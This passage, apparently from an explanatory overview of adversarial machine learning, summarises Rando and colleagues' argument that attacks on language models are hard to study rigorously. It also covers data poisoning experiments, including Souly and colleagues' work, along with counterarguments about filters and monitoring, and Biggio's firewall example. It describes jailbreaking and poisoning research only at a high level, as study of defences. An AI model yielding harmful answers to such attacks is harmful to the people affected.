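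Rando and colleagues expect language models to be harder still. Researchers have used gradient search against these models too, but text does not change in small steps, and people often find better attacks by hand than programs do. Success is also harder to define. An image classifier is wrong if it calls a cat a dog, but judges may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Companies also change their models without notice, so one group may be unable to repeat another's test.

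The same paper argues that poisoning experiments on leading models are infeasible because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues showed how much researchers can learn from smaller models, though they did not test the largest ones.

Rando and colleagues also present opposing views. Newer language models are harder to attack than older ones, and companies can protect a model with filters and monitoring instead of making the model itself robust. Some researchers also see the move away from toy problems as progress, because the field now studies attacks that people actually carry out. Rando and colleagues reply that these improvements mostly concern average cases, and that a determined attacker can still get harmful answers from most models. They want researchers to say whether a paper is about a real vulnerability or a scientific question, and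 to study scientific questions on small, well-defined problems.

Biggio's lecture describes one clear success, a firewall that uses machine learning to block malicious database commands. The original version stopped about 40% of the commands designed to evade it, and a more robust version stopped more than 90%. Biggio suggests that securing a model on its own may be feasible when its inputs have few dimensions and the attacker has few options. A photograph, by contrast, gives the attacker thousands of pixel values to change.
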